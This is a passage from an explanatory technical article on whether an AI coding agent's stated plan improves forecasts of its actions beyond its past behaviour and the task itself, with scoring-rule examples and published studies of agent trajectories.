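# Forecasting AI agent actions from stated plans versus from behavioural history

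## Plans, past behaviour and tasks as three sources of a forecast

An AI agent is a system, today usually a language model connected to software tools, that takes a series of actions towards a goal. Many agents write a plan before they act, and readers can use that plan to forecast what the agent will do next. They can also forecast from the task, since there are a limited number of sensible ways to fix a bug or book a flight. A third source is the agent's behavioural history, the record of its past actions, which shows its habits. The question is whether the plan improves a forecast already based on the task, or on both the task and the history.

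A person who approves an agent's plan before a run is relying on it as a forecast, so the approval is of little use if the agent then does something else. An auditor who reads the logs afterwards has to decide whether a departure from the plan is a warning sign or routine, which depends on how closely the agent normally follows its plans. Engineers who pre-compute an agent's next step to reduce waiting, for instance by loading a file before the agent requests it, care only how often the guess is right, so they can ignore the plan if past runs predict the step equally well. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) gives the higher-stakes example of a self-driving car that might run a red light to save time, where an early enough forecast makes it possible to intervene.

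### How a language-model agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the basic cycle of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness or scaffold, builds a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. If the model responds with a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call, which can take hundreds of tool calls. The prompt therefore normally contains the whole run so far. In a very long run, however, Codex replaces the accumulated text with a shorter version, so a plan from early in the run may remain only in condensed form.

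*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the pattern of reasoning, acting and observing. At step *t*, the agent has a context *c*, made up of its observations and actions so far, and picks its next action *a* with probability π(*a* | *c*). ReAct adds free text, called thoughts, to the set of possible actions. A thought changes nothing in the outside world and returns no observation, but it joins the context on which later actions depend. A written plan is one such thought. It can influence later actions because the model rereads it at every step, but the basic loop does not require the agent to carry it out.

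*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) includes an example run in which the model DeepSeek-R1, working inside a scaffold called SWE-agent, repaired a bug from a public collection of GitHub issues. The agent opened the faulty file, `nanops.py` (step 1). It wrote a test that reproduced the bug and ran it (steps 2 and 3), then edited the file (step 4). It wrote and ran a more thorough test (steps 5 to 7), edited the file again to handle corner cases (step 8), and ran the test once more (step 9) before submitting the patch.

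The record of such a run is called a trajectory, which Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) define in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* as a sequence of triples, each holding a thought, an action and the action's result. In their sample of 120 trajectories from three bug-fixing agents, the average length ranged from 6 triples for AutoCodeRover to 34 for RepairAgent. A narrower definition that includes only the actions and their results works better for forecasting, because a history that includes the thoughts may already contain the plan, and then no comparison can show what the plan contributed.

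### Three things called a plan

A declared plan is a list of steps that the agent states before carrying them out. Codex agents record their current list with a built-in tool, `update_plan`. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compares three arrangements. In the first, the agent works step by step with no plan. In the second, the agent writes a plan, which is added to the context of the same step-by-step loop, and the agent may or may not follow it. In the third, the agent chooses a type of plan and the software hands the task to an executor built to run that type. The software ensures that the shape of the run matches the declared type, so a correct forecast of that shape is evidence about the software, not about the agent's reliability. Individual actions may still be undetermined, since one executor revises the remaining steps after each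 observation and another tries several candidate plans and keeps the most promising result.

An instructed plan comes from the developer or the user. Several widely used coding scaffolds, including SWE-agent and OpenHands, put a similar plan in the system prompt: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it, and validate the patch. Liu and colleagues stress that the scaffold does not enforce this plan. For a forecaster, an instructed plan is part of the task, since it is known before the agent produces any output and is the same for every agent that receives the prompt. It also makes declared plans harder to interpret, because an agent that declares the same four steps may have copied them from its instructions.

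Search procedures produce a different kind of plan. Before each move, MuZero, a game-playing system, uses a learned model of its environment to simulate many possible futures, then takes the action that the search visited most. Chung and colleagues treat the most-visited simulated sequence as MuZero's plan. This plan is a by-product of the computation that selects the move, so it is tied far more closely to the agent's behaviour than a paragraph of text that a language model wrote twenty steps ago. MuZero can still depart from the plan, because it searches again at every step. It would be a mistake to apply results about search plans to declared plans without further evidence.

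Networks that plan without explicit search are a borderline case. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines one called DRC, whose internal activations represent a plan in terms of individual squares of its game board. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the agent's actions from those activations, one to ten steps ahead, and the classifiers only slightly outperformed the baseline. The internal plan usually did not show which of several planned paths the agent would take, so even a genuine plan need not be a list of upcoming actions.

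### Three kinds of history

"Past behaviour" can mean earlier runs by the same agent, the earlier steps of the current run, or runs by other agents. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, built this division into a neural network that predicts how simple agents will move around a grid. One part of the network summarises an agent's past episodes as its "character", and another summarises the current episode so far as its "mental state". The network's trained weights capture what agents have in common and serve as a starting assumption about any new agent.

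Their simplest experiment shows how much a history can improve a forecast. Each agent had fixed probabilities of moving up, down, left or right or staying put, whatever its surroundings. The network saw up to ten past episodes, each cut down to a single move, and had to predict the agent's first move on a new grid. With no history and no reason to favour any move, the best forecast is 20% for each. After one observed move, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the agent repeats it at (1 + α)/(1 + 5α), where α measures how evenly the agents in that population spread their moves. At α = 0.01, where almost every agent has one favourite move, a single observation raises the forecast for that move from 20% to about 96%. At α = 3, it raises it to only 25%. The trained network's predictions were close to those from Bayes' rule. A history improves a forecast substantially only when agents differ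 from one another and each is consistent.

It makes sense to count runs by other agents as information about the task. If fifty other agents have worked on the `nanops.py` bug and nearly all of them opened that file first, we can forecast that the next agent will do the same without knowing anything about that agent. An agent's behavioural history includes only the earlier steps of the current run and the agent's own earlier runs.

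This distinction is useful only if agents have habits of their own, and coding agents seem to. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, analysed 143,209 trajectories from 125 agent configurations. Profiles of how an agent searches, edits and tests were enough to identify the same configuration on a different set of code repositories, although the comparison did not fully control for the mix of tasks. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) reports that its method identified agents from their traces alone nearly 90% of the time, against 11% for random guessing. Recognising an agent from a finished trace is easier than forecasting its next step, so these results show that agents have distinct styles but not how much knowing those styles improves a forecast.

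They also bear on what "the same agent" means. Badertdinov and Golubev found that the choice of scaffold and the amount of reasoning both change how an agent searches, edits and tests. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) criticises earlier trajectory studies for running different agents on different models, which makes it hard to separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. A usable history therefore comes from the same model in the same scaffold with the same settings, and runs from before a model upgrade are closer to another agent's history.

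### Four forecasters

Four forecasters could predict the same next action from different information. The first has only the task, including what other agents did on it, and sets the task-only baseline. The second has the task and this agent's behavioural history, and sets the history baseline. The third has the task and the agent's declared plan, and the fourth has the task, the history and the plan. Each comparison between forecasters answers a different question.

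| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Task and history against task only | Does it help to know this agent? |
| Task and plan against task only | Does the plan help someone who has never seen this agent work? |
| All three against task and history | Does the plan help someone who already knows the agent's habits? |
| All three against task and plan | Does the history still help once the plan is available? |

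A plan's added predictive value is the improvement in a forecast, measured with a proper scoring rule, when a forecaster who already has the baseline information also sees the plan. This value depends on the baseline. Suppose an agent, unlike most others, always writes its tests before its fix and always says so in its plan. A forecaster new to the agent learns something from the plan, but one who has watched the agent for a month learns nothing, because they already know the habit.

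A plan can be a less accurate guide to an agent's actions overall than the agent's history and still improve a forecast based on that history, if the plan happens to be right when the agent breaks its habits. Comparing the accuracy of the two is therefore a poor test of whether the plan adds anything, though the comparison matters to someone who can use only one of them.

Published reports of experiments are not always clear about which of these forecasters was built, and the label "baseline" can mislead. Chung and colleagues trained a predictor on up to 50,000 recorded moves by each of their game-playing agents, then tested whether it could predict all of the agent's next five actions correctly. For MuZero, the predictor scored 40% from the current state and action, and 87% when it also had the search plan. The 40% already reflects much of MuZero's history, because the predictor had learned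 from MuZero's own moves, although it did not see the earlier steps of the current game. It is therefore not a task-only figure, and the 47-point gain is close to what a plan adds for a forecaster who already knows the agent, which is the more demanding comparison. However, the result is for a search plan, which has the tight link to action described above.

### The obvious path

Suppose a coding agent announces that it will find the file, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix, and then does exactly that. Almost any competent agent would have done the same, so a forecaster who had never seen the plan would have predicted the same four stages. The agreement between plan and behaviour is therefore very weak evidence that the plan was informative.

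Early work in this field already showed the obvious path, meaning the sequence of actions that most competent agents would take on a task. *SWE-agent* (2024), the paper that introduced the scaffold in the `nanops.py` example, charts the actions in 286 solved runs with the model GPT-4 Turbo. Every run began either by creating a file in which to reproduce the bug or by searching for the relevant code. From the fifth turn onwards, the two most frequent actions at every turn were editing a file and running Python. The chart covers only solved runs by a single model, so it makes behaviour look more regular than it was. A forecaster could still have used it to predict the rough outline of the next successful run without reading a plan.

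High agreement between an agent's words and actions does not by itself show that the words help forecast the actions. Bouzenia and Pradel labelled whether each action matched the thought just before it, and found a match in 96% to 99% of cases for all three agents. This is the right measurement for coherence, which they were studying, but evidence about forecasting would also need a comparison with how often the same action matched a thought taken from another agent's run at the same stage. If 95 agents in 100 run a test straight after their first edit, a forecaster who knows only that rate can be right 95% of the time, and even a perfectly truthful plan can add at most five percentage points.

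A stated plan can improve a forecast more at a fork, a point in the task where more than one next step is workable and runs diverge. *Inside the Scaffold* cites work by Ceka and colleagues on five bug-fixing agents, whose runs showed several recurring strategies, including exploring at length, trying a patch first and working from tests. Liu and colleagues found that when they removed the instructed plan, agents still followed much of the standard route, but those built on the two DeepSeek models often skipped reproducing the bug or validating the patch. Suppose an agent that often skips reproducing the bug says it will do so first. A forecast based on its history would then differ from one based on its plan, and its next few actions would show which was more accurate.

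The difficulty of a forecast also depends on how specifically the action is described. An agent fixing a bug will almost certainly edit some code at some point, but it is much less certain to edit `nanops.py` before running any test. A stated plan made up of generic stages is most likely to be right about actions that were predictable anyway, and it leaves out the details that were in doubt. A forecaster can learn more from a plan that names a file or commits to an unusual order, though such a plan is also more likely to be wrong.

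A plan can also predict an action without causing it. Knowing the plan may improve the forecast even when both the plan and the action follow from the agent's habits. The plan causes the action only if a different plan, in the same situation, would have led the agent to act differently.

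## Measuring what a plan adds to a forecast

With a logarithmic score, a plan's added predictive value is the average, over many runs, of

log q(*A* | *T*, *H*, *P*) − log q(*A* | *T*, *H*)

Here *A* is the action the agent went on to take, *T* is the task together with what other agents did on it, *H* is this agent's behavioural history up to the forecast, and *P* is its declared plan. The forecaster's probabilities are written q, so q(*A* | *T*, *H*) is the probability it gave to the action that happened, knowing only *T* and *H*. Only held-out runs count, because the forecaster could score well on runs it learned from by memorising them. Dropping *H* from both terms gives the comparison with the task-only baseline.

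With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. The gain is one bit if the plan raises the forecast for the action that happened from 25% to 50%, and the loss is one bit if the plan lowers it from 80% to 40%. The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best average score by giving the probabilities it believes. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens scores minus infinity, so in practice forecasters give every possible action at least a small probability.

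The Brier score is an alternative that prevents a single confident mistake from dominating the average. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the action happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the action happens and 0.81 if it does not. Like the logarithmic score, the Brier score is proper. But the logarithmic score is more convenient for agents that take many steps, because the scores for successive steps add up to the score for the whole sequence, which is not true of Brier scores.

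### Ideal and real forecasters

If a forecaster's probabilities are exactly right given the information it has, the average gain is the conditional mutual information between action and plan, written I(*A*; *P* | *T*, *H*). This is the entropy of the action given the task and history, minus its entropy given the task, history and plan. Entropy measures uncertainty as the average of −log p over the possible outcomes, so it is one bit for a fair coin and zero for a certain outcome. The conditional mutual information cannot be negative, and it cannot exceed the uncertainty that remains once the task and history are known.

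Real forecasters make mistakes, and their mistakes affect the measurement. Let e₀ be the bits that the forecaster without the plan loses because its probabilities are wrong, and e₁ the bits that the forecaster with the plan loses in the same way. The measured gain is then

I(*A*; *P* | *T*, *H*) + e₀ − e₁

A careless baseline makes e₀ large, which makes the plan look more valuable than it is. Okun (1960), in *The Value of Anticipations Data in Forecasting National Product*, saw this problem in surveys that ask firms and households what they intend to spend. He wrote that a favourable verdict on such data may not survive a demonstration that "equally good results can be obtained" without them. The plan's value can also be understated, because a forecaster that reads meaning into accidents of wording has a large e₁ and may do worse with the plan than without it.

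Mutual information is also symmetric, so the action provides exactly as much information about the plan as the plan does about the action. *Back to the Future* (2025) uses a closely related quantity to study how people plan sentences, and notes that this quantity is equally consistent with two accounts. The speaker may already have planned the later words, which then constrain the present one, or may choose the present word by simulating what could follow. For the same reason, a positive score cannot show whether an agent's plan caused its action.

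### A worked example with 100 runs

In a hypothetical example, a coding agent does 100 runs on similar bugs. Before each run it announces either "test first" (write a test that reproduces the bug) or "patch first" (try a fix straight away). In 68 runs it plans to test first and does. In 12 it plans to test first but patches first, in another 12 it plans to patch first but tests first, and in 8 it plans to patch first and does.

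The agent's action matched its stated plan in 76 of 100 runs. The agent tested first in 80 of the 100 runs, so a forecaster who ignored the plans and always predicted "test first" would have been right more often than one who relied on them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for matches that would occur by chance. If plan and action were unrelated, both would be "test first" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of runs and both "patch first" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is the observed agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. With observed agreement of 76%, kappa is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

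Kappa measures agreement between plans and actions, but a plan can be useful for forecasting even when the agent doesn't follow it. An agent that always did the opposite of its plan would have a negative kappa, yet anyone who had noticed the pattern could use the plan to forecast its actions perfectly. Okun made this point about household surveys, where people bought far more cars and appliances than they had said they would. He argued that stated intentions could still help predict purchases, as long as the relationship between the two was stable.

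The logarithmic score handles both problems. Without the plan, the best forecast is 80% for "test first", and the remaining uncertainty is 0.72 bits per run. The forecast rises to 85% when the agent's plan is "test first", because the agent tested first in 68 of those 80 runs. It falls to 60% when the plan is "patch first", because the agent still tested first in 12 of those 20 runs.

| Plan | Action | Runs | Forecast for that action without the plan | With the plan | Gain per run (bits) |
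|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test first | Test first | 68 | 80% | 85% | +0.09 |
| Test first | Patch first | 12 | 20% | 15% | −0.42 |
| Patch first | Test first | 12 | 80% | 60% | −0.42 |
| Patch first | Patch first | 8 | 20% | 40% | +1.00 |

The gains and losses sum to about 4 bits over the 100 runs, or 0.04 bits per run, compared with an initial uncertainty of 0.72 bits per run. More than half of the total gain, before subtracting losses, comes from the eight runs in which the agent announced the unusual route and then took it. The Brier score improves from 0.16 to 0.15. If the researcher had counted only correct guesses, they would have found no improvement, because "test first" remains the better guess whichever plan the agent stated.

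These figures use the same 100 runs to set the probabilities and to score them, which overstates the gain slightly. Noise is a more serious problem. The gain varies so much from run to run that, with 100 held-out runs, the standard error would be about 0.035 bits, nearly as large as the gain. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 bits would take around 1,250 runs.

Suppose the log mixes two models, with 50 runs each. Model X always plans to test first and always does. Model Y plans to test first in 60% of runs and tests first in 60% of runs, but its actions are unrelated to its plans. Model Y's runs therefore divide into 18, 12, 12 and 8 across the four rows of the table, and adding Model X's 50 runs to the top row gives the counts above.

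When the forecaster knows which model is running, Model X's action is certain and Model Y's has an entropy of 0.97 bits. The average is 0.49 bits, down from 0.72. This reduction of about 0.24 bits is six times the reduction from knowing the plan. Once the forecaster knows the model, the plan adds nothing, because Model X's plan never varies and Model Y tests first 60% of the time regardless of its plan.

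The original 0.04 bits were still a real gain for a forecaster who did not know which model was acting. A "patch first" plan could only have come from Model Y, so it identified the model. A history baseline would already have included that information from earlier runs, so the plan would have added nothing.

Adding the history can also raise the plan's value. Suppose two agents each announce one of two routes at random, and one always takes the route it announced while the other always takes the opposite one. The plan is useless to a forecaster who cannot tell the agents apart, but it provides one bit of information about the route if the history shows which agent is which.

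### What an observer can learn from a plan

An observer who has seen everything the agent has seen, including the files it opened and the output of every command, could still learn three things from the agent's plan. The first is the result of a random choice. Language models usually produce text by sampling, so the same prompt may lead to a plan to test first in one run and to patch first in another, and the written plan shows which was sampled. The second is a tendency of the agent that the observer did not know about, as with the two models above. The third is the result of some computation. An agent may have reasoned at length about an error message before concluding that the fault is in the date parser, and a reader of the plan gets that conclusion without repeating the reasoning.

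An ideal observer who knows the agent's policy would gain only from the random choice. To know the policy is to know the probability of every plan and every action in every context. With unlimited computing power, this observer can work out the chance of each possible plan *p* in context *c*, and the chance of action *a* after each plan, and average them:

π(*a* | *c*) = Σ π(*p* | *c*) π(*a* | *c*, *p*)

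Reading the plan replaces the average over all plans with the term for the plan the agent wrote. This changes the forecast only if more than one plan was possible and different plans lead to different actions. The agent's tendencies are already in π, and the observer has already done any computation the agent could do. If the software always picks the model's most probable next word, and nothing else in the system is random, only one plan is possible in a given context and the gain is zero. If the agent chooses between two routes at random with equal probability, writes down its choice and follows it, the gain is one bit, which no amount of past behaviour could have supplied.

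A researcher who can rerun the agent can estimate this quantity without being an ideal observer. They would start the agent many times from the same context, let it write a new plan each time, and measure the entropy of the next action across runs. Then they would hold one plan's text fixed, resample only the action, measure the entropy again, and repeat this for other plans. The average drop in entropy is the ideal observer's gain. For Model Y, both measurements would give 0.97 bits, so the drop would be zero. The method needs no assumptions about the forecaster, but reruns take a lot of compute, and some environments do not allow an exact restart.

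### Usable information for limited forecasters

Unlike the ideal observer, a human reviewer has perhaps two minutes and cannot compute a large model's policy. A plan may therefore be very helpful to the reviewer even when the context already implies everything in it.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, introduced a measure for this situation. Their example is an intercepted, encrypted message. In the standard theory, the message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because an observer with infinite computing power could decrypt it. For anyone else, it is almost useless until somebody decrypts it. Under the standard theory's data processing inequality, no computation on a piece of data can increase its information about something else. Xu and colleagues argue that this is the wrong rule for observers with limited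 resources.

Their measure starts from a set 𝒱 of prediction rules that the observer is able to use. The 𝒱-entropy of an outcome *Y* is the lowest average logarithmic loss that any rule in the set can achieve. The 𝒱-information from *X* to *Y* is the reduction in that loss when the rules may also use *X*:

I𝒱(*X* → *Y*) = H𝒱(*Y*) − H𝒱(*Y* | *X*)

(The H in this formula is entropy, unrelated to the history *H*.) When 𝒱 contains every possible rule, the result is ordinary mutual information. For a declared plan, the natural approach is to give both predictors the task and history, then compare the lowest loss without the plan to the lowest loss with it. A deterministic agent's plan then adds nothing for the ideal observer but may help a hurried reviewer a great deal, as a decrypted message would. Unlike mutual information, this measure is asymmetric, since it can be easy to predict *Y* from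 *X* and hard to do the reverse.

How much the plan adds therefore depends on the forecaster. A very weak forecaster may gain nothing because it can't connect the plan's wording with the agent's tool calls, while a very strong one may gain little because it has already worked out the same plan. The gain is likely to be largest for forecasters in between. A result from a small model does not carry over to a large model or a human, and the gain may shrink as forecasters improve, even if the agent stays the same.

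Xu and colleagues require that an observer always be free to ignore the extra information, so 𝒱-information is never negative. This guarantee holds only for the average under the best rule in the set. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which uses the same framework, notes that the value for a single case is negative when the model would have done better to ignore the input, as happened in 24 of the 100 runs above. It also notes that averaging these single-case values over part of the data does not, strictly speaking, give the 𝒱-information for that part, because the model learned from a different distribution. Someone who trains a forecaster on all steps and then reports its gain only at forks should describe the result as an average gain at forks, since a forecaster trained on forks alone might do better.

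Some steps of a plan are also more informative to a given reader than others. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) describes an agent that estimates what its observer believes and uses that estimate to decide which planned actions to announce. It compares the possible combinations of a given number of actions and selects the one with the highest information gain about the rest of the plan. In a user study, the most informative actions were on average those that directly achieved part of the goal, followed by those that best distinguished between the possibilities the observer had in mind. The study measured how well people could infer a plan, not whether the agent then carried it out, but it suggests that one or two lines may provide most of a long plan's value.

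### Choices that change the answer

Before computing any score, a researcher has to decide whether the action to be forecast is the exact command, the name of the tool, or a broad phase such as exploring, editing or testing. The information a plan gives about the exact command is the sum of what it gives about the phase, about the tool once the phase is known, and about the remaining details once the tool is known. Suppose every agent begins a task by opening a file, and each of 16 files is equally likely. If an agent always opens the file its plan names, the plan gives four bits of information about the exact command but none about the phase or tool, so a researcher who recorded only tool names would conclude that the plan added nothing to the forecast.

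*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) shows how much the definition of the target can matter. It tests how well language-model agents, playing a human and a robot who work together, predict each other's actions. The original scoring gave credit for naming an action the partner was already doing. An agent that saw its partner walking down a hallway could answer "navigate" and get the action type right without anticipating anything. When the researchers counted only the next action, accuracy on action type fell by an average of 16 percentage points across 32 combinations of model, available information and role. When the type was right, accuracy on the action's details hardly changed (52.2% to 52.4%). An easy target inflates the accuracy of both baseline and plan-based forecasts, so it can hide a real difference between them as well as make them look more skilful than they are.

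A plan's added value also depends on how many steps ahead the forecast looks. At the start of a run, the forecaster may have only the plan, the task and earlier runs to go on. By step 20 the forecaster has also seen 19 actions, and once the agent has created a test file, its stated intention to write a test adds no new information. The plan's added value for the next step will therefore tend to fall as the run goes on, unless the agent updates the plan. For actions further ahead, recent steps are less of a guide and the plan could be worth more, but the agent also has more time to change its mind, and it is not obvious in advance which effect is stronger. The Cleveland Fed's *How Credible are Capital Spending Surveys as Forecasts?* (1990) found that firms' spending plans for a full year were relatively reliable, while their quarterly plans were often less accurate than other inexpensive forecasts.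 Okun explained a similar pattern by noting that plans become more definite as the date approaches, but exact timing matters more over a short period, and deliveries and building work run late. An agent's plan can likewise be right that the agent will run the tests but wrong about the step.

How the data is split into training and test sets affects how much a plan appears to add to a forecast. If runs on the same bug appear in both sets, the baseline forecaster can learn which file most agents open for that bug, so the plan adds little. If the test set contains only new tasks, the baseline can use only general habits, and the plan will usually appear to add more. A company needs the first kind of test if its agent repeats the same few jobs, and the second if its agent gets new problems every day. In either case, all the steps of a run must stay in the same set, because neighbouring steps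 are so similar that training on some would partly reveal the others.

A score should also be compared with the noise ceiling, the best result that any forecaster could achieve given the agent's own randomness. Nobody who sees only the context can forecast Model Y's first action correctly more than 60% of the time. A forecaster that manages 58% is therefore close to the best possible result, even though another forecaster might score 85% on an agent with a ceiling of 99%. Rerunning the agent from the same context gives an estimate of the ceiling. A plan that records a random choice can raise the ceiling, from 50% to 100% for the agent that tosses a coin. A plan that only saves the forecaster some work brings its score closer to the ceiling without changing the ceiling itself.

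If an agent states the same four-step plan on every run, a forecaster who already knows the agent learns nothing from reading it again, so the plan adds no predictive value even if the agent always follows it perfectly. Kappa is undefined for an agent like Model X, because chance agreement is already 100% and the formula divides zero by zero. For a reviewer who wants to know whether the agent does what it promised, the 100% agreement is the relevant figure, and it is reassuring. Testing whether the plan causes the agent to take those steps would require an experiment such as a plan swap, which substitutes a plan from another run.

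### Precedents in people and firms

Psychologists have compared stated intentions with past behaviour for decades. Ouellette and Wood (1998), in *Habit and Intention in Everyday Life*, pooled 64 studies. Thirteen of these reported a regression predicting later behaviour from both, and in 11 of the 13 past behaviour was a significant predictor beyond intention. For things that people do daily or weekly in stable settings, such as wearing a seat belt, past behaviour had a standardised weight of 0.45 and intention 0.27. For rare acts in changing settings, such as getting a flu shot, the weights were 0.12 and 0.62. The pooled correlations imply that adding intention to past behaviour raises the share of variance explained from about 41% to 45% for the frequent acts, and from about 14% to 46% for the rare ones. (Xu and colleagues show that explained variance is a form of 𝒱-information, for observers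 limited to linear rules.) Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002), in *Habits in everyday life*, cite further studies with the same pattern. The psychologist Icek Ajzen objected that it explains nothing to say that someone is on time because they are punctual. That is a fair complaint about explanation, but a forecaster only needs the behaviour to continue. The averages hide large differences between studies, and most studies relied on people's own reports of what they had done. If agents are similar, their plans should add most on unfamiliar tasks, but this is a guess that needs testing, because a language model does not acquire its habits by repeating an act in daily life.

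Economists have made much the same comparison using firms' announced investment plans. Okun reports that, from 1948 to 1956, plans collected early in the year differed from actual US spending on plant and equipment by 3% on average. The average error was 11% for forecasts that assumed a repeat of the previous year and 8% for those that projected its last quarter forward. The plans were also generally more accurate than an equation based on past profits. Individual firms' plans were much less reliable. In both 1949 and 1955, only about a quarter of the manufacturers in the government's sample came within 20% of their own plans, but their errors largely cancelled out in the total. Errors can't cancel in this way when forecasting a single agent's next step. Later work confirms that total planned and actual investment track each other closely. Lamont's *Investment Plans and Stock Returns* (2000)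 finds that plans explain more than three quarters of the variation in annual investment growth, and Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer report a correlation of 0.78 between finance chiefs' planned and realised investment growth. However, those figures correspond to raw agreement. Kopcke's *Forecasting Investment with Models and Surveys of Capital Spending* examined what plans added to forecasts that already used other economic variables, and found that since the 1970s they had improved forecasts only marginally. In the short term, past investment and output reduced errors more than the surveys did.

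## Forecasting from the task alone

Economists who test investment plans can use last year's spending as a baseline, but researchers who study coding agents have to build one. A task-only baseline may use the bug report, the code repository, the instructions in the prompt and other agents' runs, but no information about the agent whose actions it forecasts.

Forecasting from the task alone works best before the run starts. A task-only forecast of step 12 has to ignore the agent's first 11 actions and rely on what other agents did at step 12, when some were still reading code and others had nearly finished. Questions about the whole run, such as whether the agent will write a test before its first edit, avoid this problem.

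### Building the baseline

Some steps have to come in a certain order because one action makes another possible. An agent has to find a file before editing it and write a patch before testing it. Suppose a forecaster divides a bug fix into navigating to the relevant code (N), reproducing the bug with a new test (R), patching the code (P) and validating the patch (V). A serious attempt needs N and then P. R and V are optional, because an agent can submit an untested edit, but by definition R comes before P and V comes after it. This leaves six routes: N P, N P V, N R P, R N P, N R P V and R N P V. A forecaster who knew only this would give each route a probability of one in six, which is an uncertainty of about 2.6 bits.

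Preconditions rule out some routes, and other agents' runs show which of the remaining routes agents prefer. Suppose that of 20 other agents on the same bug, 14 began by opening the file named in the report, 6 by searching, and none by writing a test. If the forecaster adds one to each count so that no option gets a probability of zero, the forecasts are 15/23, 7/23 and 1/23, or about 65%, 30% and 4%. These frequencies are a better baseline than the most common route alone because they show how much agents vary.

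Agents vary a lot in how they act, even on the same task. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) describes two runs on one of the simplest tasks in *SWE-bench*, a family of test sets made from real software issues. The task was a one-line fix in the Django web framework. An agent built on Claude 4 Sonnet read the code, reproduced the bug, fixed it and verified the fix. An agent built on GPT-4 created a file, searched, then edited, and failed after 28 syntax errors.

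*Trajectory shapes*, an analysis on the blog of the software company nilenso, compares Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 730 tasks each from SWE-bench Pro, using the same scaffold. Sonnet started editing about 35% of the way through a run, and GPT-5 about 50%. Sonnet took roughly three verification steps for every edit, while GPT-5 took one for every three edits. About 40% of GPT-5's runs contained no verification at all, so a baseline built from Sonnet's runs would predict far too much verification for GPT-5.

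That 40% is probably too high. nilenso labelled commands without regard to when they ran, so rerunning a reproduction script after the fix would count as reproducing the bug again, not as verifying the fix. The charts also leave out failed commands, which made up about a fifth of GPT-5's steps. The difference between the models is large enough that it would probably remain if both problems were fixed, but its exact size depends on how the commands were labelled.

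The task makes it easier to forecast where an agent will work than what it will do there. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared the agents OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus on the same sets of issues. Even among failed runs, 72% to 81% changed the right files, judged against the developers' fix. In one Django case, OpenHands and SWE-agent both reproduced the bug, but SWE-agent then tried to change how the software creates a class, while OpenHands tried to change how it handles database fields. Only Prometheus found the simpler repair. Majgaonkar and colleagues took their case studies from issues that only one of the three agents had solved, which makes the agents look more different than they usually are.

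Using only agents with a similar success rate is unlikely to be enough to improve the baseline. According to *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, agents with nearly the same results can have reproducibly different workflows.

A generic plan is useful when few other agents have attempted the task. The researcher asks a model that will not carry out the task to list the steps, then gives the list to the forecaster in place of the agent's own plan. If the two plans improve the forecast equally, the agent's plan contained nothing useful beyond what an outsider could have written. The generic plan leaves out anything the agent would learn from running commands, and it reflects the habits of the model that wrote it. If that model is closely related to the agent, the plan also contains information about the agent, so the forecast is no longer based on the task alone.

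The instructed plan in SWE-agent's system prompt is generic, since it doesn't refer to any particular bug. To find out how well this plan forecasts behaviour, a researcher could remove it from the prompt and see what agents do without it.

### How Liu and colleagues measure compliance

Liu and colleagues ran that experiment as part of a larger study of whether agents follow the plans they are given. They analysed 21,120 trajectories from SWE-agent running on four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, a 24-billion-parameter coding model. Most runs were on 497 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a set of Python issues that human reviewers had checked.

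Each model worked under eight settings. One used the standard plan, N R P V, and one had no plan. Two removed a phase, either reproduction or validation. Two added a step, either running the repository's existing tests at the start and end or writing a summary of the changes before submission. One moved reproduction to after patching, and the last repeated the standard plan every five steps.

The researchers reduced each run to a string of letters, one for each phase, to compare it with its plan. The method comes from *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025), which represents a run as a graph of actions and condenses it into a short sequence. A new test counts as R before the first edit to the application code and as V afterwards. Running the repository's existing tests is outside the standard plan. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand, and their labels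 agreed almost perfectly with the automatic ones (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement). The sample contained only the first occurrence of each standard phase, so they did not check the labels for actions outside the plan.

The compliance score has three components, each with a maximum of 1:

- Coverage is the share of the plan's phases that appear at least once.
- Order is the largest number of phases that first appear in the planned sequence, divided by the number of phases in the plan.
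- Fidelity is the number of phases in the plan, divided by that number plus the number of other kinds of activity in the run.

The overall score is their geometric mean:

PC = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

One of the paper's example runs starts with four reproduction steps and then three navigation steps. The first edit comes at step 8 and the first validation at step 10. All four phases appear, so coverage is 1. In the plan's order, N R P V, the phases first appear at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequence has three members (1, 8, 10), so order is 3/4. If the run contained nothing outside the plan, fidelity is 1 and the overall score is 0.75^(1/3), or about 0.91. Running one existing test would reduce fidelity to 4/5 and the overall score to about 0.84. Running fifty would give the same scores as running one, because fidelity counts the kinds of activity in a run,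 not how often each occurs.

A missing phase lowers the score twice, through both coverage and order. Scores still tend to be high, because the labels and preconditions fix much of the sequence. The six routes above would score as follows against the standard plan, assuming no activity outside it.

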